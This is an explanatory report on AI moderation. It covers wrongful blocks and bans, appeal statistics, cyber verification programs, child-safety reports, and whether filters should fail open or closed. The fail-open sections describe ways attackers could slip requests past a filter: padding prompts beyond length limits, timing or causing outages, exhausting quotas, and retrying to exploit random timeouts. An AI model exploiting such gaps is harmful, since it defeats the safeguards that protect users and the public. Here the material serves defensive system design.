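Some of these samples are very small, and all of them include only cases that somebody chose to contest. Still, they suggest that platforms are too strict about restricted goods, where a higher threshold for removal might help. For violence and scams, reviewers often disagreed both with decisions to remove content and with decisions to leave it up, so changing the threshold won't be enough and those filters need to become more accurate.

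Language may be part of the problem. Most of digiQ's disputes concerned hate speech in Slovak that automated filters had missed or that the platforms had not assessed at all. A platform that tests its filters mainly in English could easily overlook these failures.

Winning an appeal often changes little, whether it concerns harmful content or a ban. After a football match between Liverpool and Galatasaray in March 2026, the nonprofit Vigilia Tech contested hundreds of racist Instagram posts, many of them comparing Black players to monkeys. By the time of its report, the Appeals Centre had reviewed 20 of the posts and found that Meta should remove them all, but several were still online. The Centre had sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on disputes from the three campaigning organizations, and knew of only a handful that had been carried out.

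## Can a user of an AI service get a wrongful block or ban reversed?

Users can often get a wrongful block or ban reversed, but the remedy depends on what the service did. When a filter blocks a single request, the user can sometimes ask the company to review it, though rewording the question is usually quicker. A banned user can appeal, and Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans in the first half of 2026. People whose work keeps setting off the filter can ask the company to verify them in advance, so that the filter blocks them less often. None of these remedies can undo a report to the authorities.

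### One blocked request

Feedback on a blocked request mostly helps later users. Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), an email to a newly verified security customer, links to a form for reporting suspected false positives. Anthropic staff review the specific block and use the feedback to refine the filter. In the email, Anthropic does not promise a deadline or an answer to the original request.

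OpenAI asks verified security customers who report a block to send its support team the request's ID, the time, the exact error and a short description of the task. It also tells them to leave out confidential data and the targets of any attack code. A penetration tester, whom companies pay to break into their systems, may therefore have to argue that a request was legitimate without showing whose system it concerned. Gathering these details is hardly worthwhile unless the same block keeps recurring.

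### Anthropic's figures on bans and appeals

To appeal against a ban, a Claude user logs in with the banned account and fills out a form. Anthropic warns that replies are slower than normal because of a recent launch. The company publishes its totals every six months, in updates to its Transparency Hub from February 2025, August 2025, January 2026 and July 2026. The last two columns follow from its rounded totals:

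| Half-year | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Appeals per 100 bans | Reversals as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 10.6% |

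In the latest half-year, bans and appeals both grew about eightfold, but reversals grew about 25-fold. Anthropic doesn't explain why, and the totals don't show whether it banned more innocent people, perhaps through a few errors that each hit many accounts, or whether its reviewers became more generous.

These counts also can't show how often the safety filters are wrong, because Anthropic bans people for other reasons too. Someone who opens an account from an unsupported country can lose it without writing a suspicious prompt. The two updates from 2025 mention only violations of the usage policy, while the two from 2026 add the terms of service and the rules on supported regions, so the later counts may cover more kinds of ban. That doesn't explain the jump in 2026, since both updates from that year describe bans in the same way.

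As on social media, the people who appeal aren't a random sample, so 10.6% isn't the error rate for all bans. Anthropic reversed 0.37% of its bans, or about 42,000, and presumably at least that many were mistaken. If the users who didn't appeal were innocent as often as those who did, the total would be about 1.2 million. The real number is probably between the two, which is too wide a range to tell whether the system works well.

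Even 10.6% may understate a user's chance of winning an appeal, because Anthropic seems to count appeals filed, and some of those filed in June were probably still undecided when the half-year ended.

People banned from Claude's Free, Pro, Max and Ultra plans can still log in and export their data even if they lose their appeal, although Anthropic may restrict what they get, depending on the violation. A novelist with a draft in Claude, for example, could download it and continue elsewhere.

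### OpenAI's limits and blocked identifiers

OpenAI's *Transparency and content moderation* promises to reverse an action if the user's appeal succeeds, but the company does not appear to publish how often that happens. Its rules for contesting a decision depend on the action:

| OpenAI's action | How long it lasts | How to contest it |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Doesn't restrict the account by itself | Appeal link in the email, or a form |
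| Limit on cybersecurity access through the API | Seven days | Contact support |
| Temporary suspension | Depends on the notice | Appeal link in the email |
| Account closure | Permanent | Appeal link in the email, or a form |
| Block on one end user's identifier | Permanent for now | OpenAI can't lift it |

OpenAI tells people who lost their account without getting an email to contact support instead.

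A second seven-day rule applies to developers. If an organization's requests repeatedly reach a high risk level, OpenAI sends a warning email, and if the requests continue for a set time, usually seven days, it cuts off the organization's access. The seven days are how long a developer has to stop the requests, not how long the limit lasts, so a developer who waits without stopping them will lose access.

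In late November 2026, OpenAI still told developers in its guide that it "cannot currently unblock an individual identifier". It currently uses these blocks against suspicious activity in biology and chemistry. In cybersecurity, it cuts off individual users only temporarily.

Suppose a chemistry student asks a tutoring app a series of questions about toxic gases before an exam, and OpenAI blocks her identifier. The app's developer may be certain she is innocent, but nobody can lift the block. The developer could give her a new identifier, but OpenAI asks developers to keep blocked users from opening new accounts, and the whole app can lose access after repeated violations. If the app hadn't sent identifiers, OpenAI might have cut off every student.

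### When the company's own system fails

OpenAI admitted that a fault had caused it to suspend accounts incorrectly on June 5, 2026. According to Pingoru (2026), a site that tracks outages, OpenAI began investigating at 1:26 p.m. UTC and announced the cause at 3:19 p.m. It restored the accounts and then worked on the subscriptions and credits that people had lost.

Users who appealed individually seem to have done worse than those who waited. In *Account Deactivated*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, rvarella asked why the company was denying appeals without explanation if a bug had caused the bans. The reply confirmed the bug and advised anyone still locked out to open a support ticket. In another thread, *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, OpenAI suggested that a user who had appealed before the general fix probably needed an individual review. OpenAI doesn't explain how someone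 could lose an appeal against a ban caused by a bug. Perhaps the person or program that handled the appeal looked at the same faulty data.

A company can correct a mistake like this without appeals once it knows which accounts the fault affected. That is much harder when a filter's errors affect people one at a time and have different causes.

### Appeals without reasons

One well-documented reversal took 11 days. A security researcher who goes by log4j had used OpenAI's tools to reverse engineer their own Samsung television, which means taking its software apart to learn how it works. On October 23, 2026, OpenAI closed the account for "cyber abuse", and the researcher lost access to about $500 in credit, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026). Three days later, an OpenAI engineer wrote publicly that the company didn't prohibit reverse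 engineering. The engineer called such blocks "mostly accidental", as quoted by Koebler (2026) in *'Reverse Engineer Anything'*. The account stayed closed for another eight days before OpenAI restored it and apologized.

That researcher was well known, and the case had caused a public argument. Other users describe appeals that went nowhere:

- In *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, a recruiter had been pasting the résumés of security specialists into ChatGPT to match them with jobs. OpenAI rejected the appeal with a standard message and refused to consider another.
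- In *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, a developer who had received a warning explained the whole project in an appeal. The answer didn't identify the prompt, the rule or what to avoid in future.
- In *My Pro 5x Account Received a False “Cyber Abuse” Warning Email*, a user had been working on ordinary web pages. The reply from OpenAI's side was that normal development can resemble misuse, and that only a manual review could confirm the cause.

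Nobody outside OpenAI can check these accounts, and they come from people who chose to complain. If they are accurate, the recruiter could guess that the attack terms in the résumés had caused the problem and explain why they were there, but the developer did not know what to explain.

On a social media platform in the EU, the law would entitle both of them to a statement of reasons and an outside review. Users of AI services may not have these rights. Anthropic, for example, publishes reports under the Digital Services Act only for the Claude.ai features that the law covers.

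### Who can get verified

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out who can join each of the program's three tiers:

| Tier | Who can apply | Examples of the work it allows | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organizations and individuals on paid plans | Analyzing malicious software, responding to break-ins, confirming that a flaw is real | Two days |
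| Red Team Access | Organizations, for up to 75 users | Authorized break-in tests, writing attack code | Two weeks, but currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Organizations, for up to 25 users | Authorized tests of power grids or bank transfer systems | None; Anthropic reviews each case with the US government |

Individuals have to show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Freelance penetration testers who apply as individuals can get only Defense Access, even if their whole job is breaking into systems with permission. A small testing firm without a recognized accreditation or similar proof can apply for Red Team Access, but it needs at least two certified testers, a year-old business registration and evidence of recent work.

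The program leaves out other legitimate users too. Approval covers an organization's own systems, so a security firm needs separate permission to work for clients, and it can't yet offer them a product that lets them prompt the model themselves. In an October 2026 version of the rules, Anthropic said it is more cautious about organizations that mainly serve the military, intelligence agencies or police, because they might pass the abilities on or use them for something else. These exclusions make sense if Anthropic thinks it can't follow what happens to an answer afterward, but they have little to do with whether a particular request is harmful.

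Some approved users stay blocked for clerical reasons. An approval covers one organization account, so it doesn't carry over to an employee's personal workspace. In Anthropic's console for developers, a company that exceeds its user limit loses access in every workspace until it is back under the limit. The limit for Red Team Access is 75 people, including administrators, so adding a 76th would block everyone.

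OpenAI now runs its Trusted Access for Cyber program under the name Daybreak. Daybreak Blue removes some blocks for approved defenders. Daybreak Red, which needs a separate approval, gives access to a specialist cybersecurity model. Neither removes every safeguard, so a verified user can still get an error, a refusal or a fallback. Individuals must also protect their accounts with a physical security key.

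Anthropic lets applicants who fail verification reapply after seven days with better evidence. OpenAI allows them no retries or appeals, and its support staff can't change or explain the result, even though users it has banned can ask for a review. An applicant wrongly refused verification loses less than a banned user, because they keep the ordinary models, but the mistake is harder to correct.

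Biologists have fewer options. Anthropic's cybersecurity program leaves its biology filters unchanged. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* describes a plan for heads of academic or nonprofit laboratories, who can add their researchers. The plan gives them more use of Claude, but limits on biology and chemistry remain. A biologist who runs a startup doesn't qualify. According to Forkast, Anthropic was still developing verified access to Fable 5's advanced biology abilities after the August update to the model's filter.

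OpenAI offers a less restricted service for biology, but only to select institutions that have service agreements with it. OpenAI acknowledges in *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some beneficial research. Independent researchers cannot apply, even though they may face the most friction.

### Verified users who lost their accounts

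Verification doesn't always protect a user from a ban. A second wave of complaints reached OpenAI's forum around June 25, 2026. In the thread *Pro 20x Account Deactivated Due to Potential Guardrail False Positives*, at least two people who had lost their accounts wrote that OpenAI had approved them for its cybersecurity program. One of them had been doing the same kind of work for weeks or months. Others reported that OpenAI had rejected their appeals within minutes. A reply from the company's side promised an investigation but gave no timeframe.

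Some users suspected that the bans were linked to a billing or fraud-detection fault. OpenAI's *Small Number of Users Have Incorrectly Cancelled Subscription* (2026) confirms a billing fault that day but doesn't mention bans.

One user in the thread did get their account back, with an apology. They had paid for a subscription on June 7 and lost access on June 25, but OpenAI restored the account on the free plan, so they lost paid time. The user no longer trusted the service, exported all their data and was reluctant to subscribe again.

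In another wave of bans in November, OpenAI banned without notice a user who paid $200 a month, belonged to the cybersecurity program and protected the account with a physical key, according to 金融界's *ChatGPT突现封号风波，200美元Pro用户也遭殃* (2026). The user guessed that connecting through servers in different regions had caused the ban. OpenAI pointed people to its appeal form but did not say why it had banned the accounts or how many it had banned, according to 每经网's *ChatGPT突然大规模封号，包括付费用户* (2026).

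If that guess is right, verification couldn't have helped, because it relaxes the cybersecurity filter but not the checks for stolen or shared accounts. Verified users also do more work that looks like an attack, so a ban system that ignores their verification will flag them more often than ordinary users. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether this happened, but a company can prevent it by having a person review any ban of a verified user before it takes effect.

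OpenAI has also withdrawn verification because of its own mistake. After fixing a technical fault in the process, it removed Daybreak Blue from the people affected and apologized. Those who received an email could reapply under the current requirements, but were not guaranteed to regain access.

### Reports to child-protection authorities

Of all the actions a service can take, a report to the authorities is the hardest to undo. Anthropic sends its reports of suspected child sexual abuse to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a US organization that passes such reports on to the police. It made 15,079 reports in the first half of 2026:

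| What led to the report | Reports |
|---|---|
| A match with a known image | 12,614 |
| A classifier's judgment of new material | 2,018 |
| Other concerns, such as grooming or trafficking | 193 |

These categories add up to 14,825, 254 fewer than the total, and Anthropic doesn't explain the difference. It reported 5,005 pieces of content in the previous half-year and 613 in the one before that. The increase is hard to interpret because Anthropic switched from counting pieces of content to counting reports, and had also added classifiers to a system that in early 2025 only looked for known images.

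The two main methods of detecting abuse images make different mistakes. One computes a short code, called a hash, from a file and compares it with a list of hashes of abuse images that others have already identified. A parent's new photo of a child's rash isn't on that list. The other method uses a classifier, which can detect abuse in images that nobody has reviewed before but can also mistake a medical photo for abuse. The photos that led police to investigate two fathers were new images of this kind.

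If one in 100 of the classifier's reports was wrong, Anthropic would have made about 20 false reports in six months. That is very few compared with 11.4 million bans, but each one could bring the police to an innocent family's home. Anthropic doesn't say in these figures whether a person looks at each new image before the company reports it. The case for such a check is strong, because with only about 11 classifier reports a day, the longer queue would matter less than the chance of a mistake. The check would have to be fast, though, because even a day's delay could matter to a child in danger.

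A report can also name the wrong person even when the image is illegal. *Company API account wrongly deactivated over a child-safety flag* describes a company that had used OpenAI's models only for three small demonstrations on its website. The company suspected that someone had stolen its access key, but it lost its appeal. If OpenAI also reported an account whose key had been stolen, the police would first investigate the victim of the theft.

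OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* describes how the company reviews the context of suspected violence before deciding what to do, since an automated system may miss a user's intent. A banned user can appeal afterward. But if OpenAI has already reported the user to the police, a successful appeal restores the account without undoing the report.

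## What should happen when the filter itself stops working?

A filter sometimes returns no verdict because it has crashed, run out of capacity or taken too long. The service can then block the unchecked content, which is called failing closed, or let it through, which is called failing open. Failing open can make sense for a homework helper, but it is a poor choice for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. A service that plans ahead often has a better option than either.

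### A missing verdict is not a bad verdict

Failing closed and failing open only concern requests for which the filter returns no verdict. People often confuse failing closed with being strict. A filter that blocks "What is protein?" is too strict, but it is working, because it has returned a verdict.

The difference matters because a verdict is evidence of whether a request is harmful. In the earlier example, about 16% of flagged requests were harmful. If the filter crashes before it checks a request, the service has no such evidence, so the chance that the request is harmful is the same as for all traffic, which was 0.01%. A rule that suits flagged requests may be far too strict for unchecked ones.

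Model Armor, a filter that Google sells to businesses for their AI systems, shows how many ways a verdict can go missing:

- The filter is unreachable or has an internal error.
- The customer has used up its quota. By default, Google Cloud allows each project 1,200 requests to the filter per minute, and further requests return an error.
- The text is too long. Google Cloud returns a notice that the filter skipped the check.
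- The filter doesn't cover that kind of content. Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* warns that this version can't check prompts containing documents or uploaded files.

Gaps in coverage can be the hardest to notice. Some of the Google servers through which agents use other software skip Model Armor, without writing an error or log entry, if it isn't available in the jurisdiction the request came from. Google Cloud marks only one of more than 50 listed products as doing this, but a fail-closed setting can't help there because nothing signals a failure. A developer could look for such gaps by sending a harmless test phrase through every route and checking that the filter blocks it.

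A missing verdict can also be suspicious. An attacker may pad a prompt until it is too long for the filter to check, whereas a crash in Google's data center usually has nothing to do with what the user wrote. A service therefore has reason to block overlong prompts even if it lets requests through during a crash.

### Which way should a door fail?

In 1975, the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder included "fail-safe defaults" in a list of principles for secure systems. Under this principle, a system refuses access unless a rule grants it. They argued that a mistake in such a system tends to cause a wrongful refusal, which someone soon notices, while a mistake in a system that grants access by default may go unnoticed. They were writing about access to stored information, but the argument also applies to crashed filters, because users complain when a chatbot stops answering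 but few will complain when its filter stops working.

Smith (2012) illustrates the principle with a shop's emergency exit, which lets people inside get out but doesn't let outsiders in. Smith notes that security specialists often rephrase the principle as "deny by default", which is narrower because the original wording also applies to safety systems, where refusing can be the dangerous choice.

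American rules for exits prioritize people's lives. *Design and Construction Requirements for Exit Routes*, from the US workplace safety agency OSHA, forbids any device on an exit door that could restrict emergency use if the device fails. The 2024 International Building Code requires certain electric locks on stairwell doors to release when the power fails, according to an updated 2012 article by iDigHardware, a door hardware website.

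The worry is the opposite in a laboratory that handles dangerous germs. *Fail Safe vs. Fail Secure Electronic Locksets* (2020), a bulletin from NIH, the US medical research agency, says that the laboratory's doors should generally stay locked from the outside when the power fails, while still meeting the rules for letting people out. A door can do both because people enter from one side and leave from the other. A filter can't separate people so easily, because legitimate users and attackers send their requests the same way.

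The term "fail-safe" can also be confusing. In the door trade, a "fail-safe" lock opens when the power fails, and a "fail-secure" lock stays shut. OpenAI uses the same terms in a library of guardrails (filters and similar checks) for developers. The library's default "fail-safe mode" lets a request continue if a check fails to run. A programmer who had learned the term from Saltzer and Schroeder would expect the request to be blocked.

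In that mode, the library also returns the same signal for a failed check as for harmless content. If a developer misspells the name of the checking model, the application could run without that check indefinitely, while every request appears to pass.

### What current tools do by default

Many developers probably choose a filter without deciding what should happen when it fails, so they get the default. If the filter on Microsoft's Azure cloud is down or too slow, the request still completes, according to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*. The response then includes an error message, which the developer's application has to check for.

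Other tools differ. NVIDIA's *AI Runtime Security FAQ* covers NeMo Guardrails, a free library that can combine many kinds of checks. Google Cloud's *Discovery Engine V1BETA API* documents how Model Armor works with another Google product. LiteLLM, a program that passes requests to many companies' models, can connect to outside filters, including those described in LiteLLM's *Vigil Guard* and by Fiddler, which sells monitoring for AI systems.

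| Filter | Default when there is no verdict | What the developer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Azure's filter (Microsoft) | Open | Look for the error message and withhold the answer |
| Model Armor on the Gemini platform (Google Cloud) | Open if the filter is unreachable or has an error | Watch the logs for skipped checks |
| Model Armor in Discovery Engine (Google Cloud) | Closed | Choose open |
| Model Armor through LiteLLM | Closed | Choose open |
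| Vigil Guard through LiteLLM | Closed if the filter is unreachable | Choose open |
| Fiddler through LiteLLM | Closed if the filter is unreachable, open if an internal check fails | Change either setting |
| OpenAI's guardrails library | Open | Choose a strict mode that raises an error |
| NeMo Guardrails (NVIDIA) | Varies with the check and the settings | Define the behavior of custom checks |

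Model Armor fails open in one Google product, letting content through, and fails closed in another, blocking it. A company that moved its chatbot from one product to the other could reverse its policy on filter failures without changing its filter. A developer who reads only about Fiddler's first setting may believe the system fails closed, but it lets content through when a check times out.

There are reasonable arguments for both defaults. Google describes its Gemini integration as built for high availability, meaning that it keeps working when a connection fails. Penserai's tool, which checks automated actions, fails closed, meaning that it blocks any action it can't check, because people who turn on a safety check would expect it to.

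AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* explains when Amazon Bedrock's filter checks an answer, but not what happens if the check fails. NVIDIA advises developers to test how their required security checks handle timeouts, malformed results and unavailable services. That seems wise with any of these tools, since a setting that looks right may cover only one kind of failure.

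Services that fail open also need to count the requests they didn't check. *Testing Google Cloud Model Armor*, a guide from the testing software company Promptfoo, warns that a normal answer doesn't prove that screening ran. If a dashboard counts skipped checks as clean, an outage looks like a period without attacks.

### Text that arrives before the verdict

If a filter crashes partway through an answer, the service can fail closed only on text it hasn't yet delivered. By default, Bedrock checks each part of an answer before sending it, so the service could still withhold the rest. Its asynchronous mode, like Azure's, sends text before checking it, so the user may already have several unchecked paragraphs.

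NeMo Guardrails has a similar setting, and NVIDIA recommends checking first whenever a policy requires inspection before disclosure. Checking first adds delay for every user every day, whereas its benefit during an outage comes only rarely.

Running a check in parallel can be safe. One of NeMo's engines can check a prompt while the model writes its answer, which hides much of the delay. If the check blocks the prompt, the engine throws the answer away before anyone receives it.

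An agent is harder to check in parallel, because it may act before the check finishes. According to SkillShield's *The Guardrail Model*, OpenAI's kit for building agents checks the user's input in parallel by default, and only for the first agent in a chain. Developers can make the agent wait for the check instead. The delay is worthwhile if the agent can delete files, because discarding its answer won't restore them.

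### What 43 minutes a month can cost

A filter that works 99.9% of the time is down for about 43 of the 43,200 minutes in a 30-day month.

Suppose a homework helper and a biology model each receive a million requests a day, 100 of them harmful. During the 43 minutes, each receives about 30,000 requests, about three of them harmful. As before, we score the harm of a wrongful block at 10, and the harm of a leak at 1,000 for the homework helper and 1,000,000 for the biology model. These values are illustrative, and real biology models would have different traffic.

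| Policy during the outage | What happens | Cost for the homework helper | Cost for the biology model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail open | About 3 leaks | 3,000 | 3,000,000 |
| Fail closed | About 30,000 legitimate requests blocked | 300,000 | 300,000 |

The homework helper should fail open, and the biology model should fail closed. This answer is fairly robust to errors in the values. If most students come back an hour later and lose only 1 each, failing closed still does ten times as much harm as failing open for the homework helper. For the biology model, the harm from a wrongful block would have to be 100 before the two policies were equally bad.

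However, the table assumes that attackers don't know about the outage. Each service receives about 3,000 harmful requests a month, and a filter that catches 95% of them lets about 150 through. Failing open for 43 minutes at a random time lets through about three more. If attackers could wait for the outage and send every request then, all 3,000 would get through. Even the homework helper would then lose 3,000,000, ten times its loss from failing closed.

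The best argument for failing closed is that attackers can exploit outages. An attacker can find an outage by sending a forbidden request every minute until one gets through, or may be able to cause an outage by overloading the filter. Failing open is low-risk only while outages are hard to predict and hard to cause.

A filter may also fail through scattered timeouts instead of one long outage. If one check in 1,000 times out at random and the system fails open, an attacker who sends the same request 1,000 times has about a 63% chance of getting at least one through unchecked. If the system fails closed, a legitimate user who gets an error only has to try again. Failing closed therefore causes little disruption when timeouts are scattered, even for the homework helper.

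OpenAI advises developers of agents that can take sensitive cybersecurity actions to check each proposed action against what the client has authorized, ask a person about doubtful ones, and fail closed when review is unavailable. This makes sense for a penetration test, because an agent that attacks the wrong company's network can do irreversible damage, while delaying a test usually does little harm. The advice is harder to follow when the agent is fighting off an intruder, because the intruder can continue the attack while the agent waits for a reviewer.

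### When blocking does the damage

A service that fails closed goes down whenever its model or its filter does. If each works 99.9% of the time and they fail independently, the service is down for about 86 minutes a month, compared with 43 for the model alone. If it needs verdicts from five such filters, it is down for more than four hours a month.

If a service stops answering when its filter fails, a student may only be annoyed, but a nurse checking a drug dose or a person thinking about suicide may not be able to wait. For them, getting no answer can do more harm than getting an unchecked one.

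Failing closed also gives attackers a way to shut other people out. Suppose a service checks each prompt once and has Model Armor's default quota of 1,200 checks per minute. It normally receives 1,000 legitimate requests per minute, and an attacker adds 500 more. The filter then can't check 300 of the 1,500 requests. If the unchecked requests are spread evenly across all requests, failing closed blocks about 200 legitimate requests every minute, while failing open lets through about 100 of the attacker's.

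Neither policy solves this problem, but limiting each user's requests can, as long as the attacker can't open hundreds of accounts. Google's Gemini integration skips the check when the filter is unreachable but reports quota problems as errors. This distinction is useful because a customer's users can exhaust a quota much more easily than they can take down Google's filter.

Attackers can also cause false alarms, for example by planting alarming text on a web page that other people's AI assistants will read. Failing open doesn't help those people, because the filter has returned a verdict, even though it is wrong.

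Failing open is also dangerous for a crisis service, because an unchecked model might encourage someone to hurt themselves. NVIDIA recommends returning a safe response when a required check can't produce a trustworthy decision. A crisis service could show a helpline number and offer to connect the user to a person. The service can write this message in advance, so sending it requires neither the model nor the filter.

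### Between open and closed

The simplest remedy is to retry the check. If checks time out at random once in every 1,000 attempts, two in a row will time out only about once in a million requests. Google recommends waiting longer after each failed attempt, so that retries don't overload a filter that is already failing. Retrying helps little during a long outage.

A service can also keep a simpler backup filter, such as a word list or a small classifier. Suppose the backup catches only 60% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 2% of legitimate ones. During the 43-minute outage, it would let through about 1.2 harmful requests on average and block about 600 legitimate ones. Using the same loss per error as before, the total loss is about 7,200 for the homework helper, which is worse than failing open, and about 1.2 million for the biology model, which is worse than failing closed. The backup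 gives the smallest total loss when the loss from each leak is between roughly 3,300 and 245,000, so a mediocre backup is most useful for harms of moderate severity.

The backup should run on separate equipment. If the two filters are each down 0.1% of the time and fail independently, they are down together for less than three seconds a month. If they depend on the same cloud provider, a single fault may stop both.

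A company could also reduce the service until the filter works again. A tutoring app could offer stored exercises, and a coding agent could read files but not run commands. Another option is to send all requests to a weaker model, if that model is safe enough to use without the filter. OpenAI tells developers to put independent limits on the files and networks that a cybersecurity agent can reach. These limits can keep working when the filter is down, so the agent could continue with harmless parts of its job.

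A queue suits work that isn't urgent, such as summarizing a batch of documents overnight. The 30,000 requests that arrive during the outage would wait until the filter recovers. If the filter can then handle 10% more than normal traffic, clearing the backlog takes about seven hours, which is too long for a live conversation.

Finally, a service can use a different rule for each category of harm. It can let answers through when the check for copied song lyrics fails, but it should block requests about biology when the check for biological weapons fails. Without the weapons check, though, the service may not know which requests are about biology.

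A crude word list could identify them. It might stop every request that mentions a virus or a toxin, including a student's question about the flu. This would be too broad for everyday use, but during an outage the alternative may be to block every request. If the list stopped 5% of requests, about 1,500 would fail during the 43 minutes instead of 30,000.
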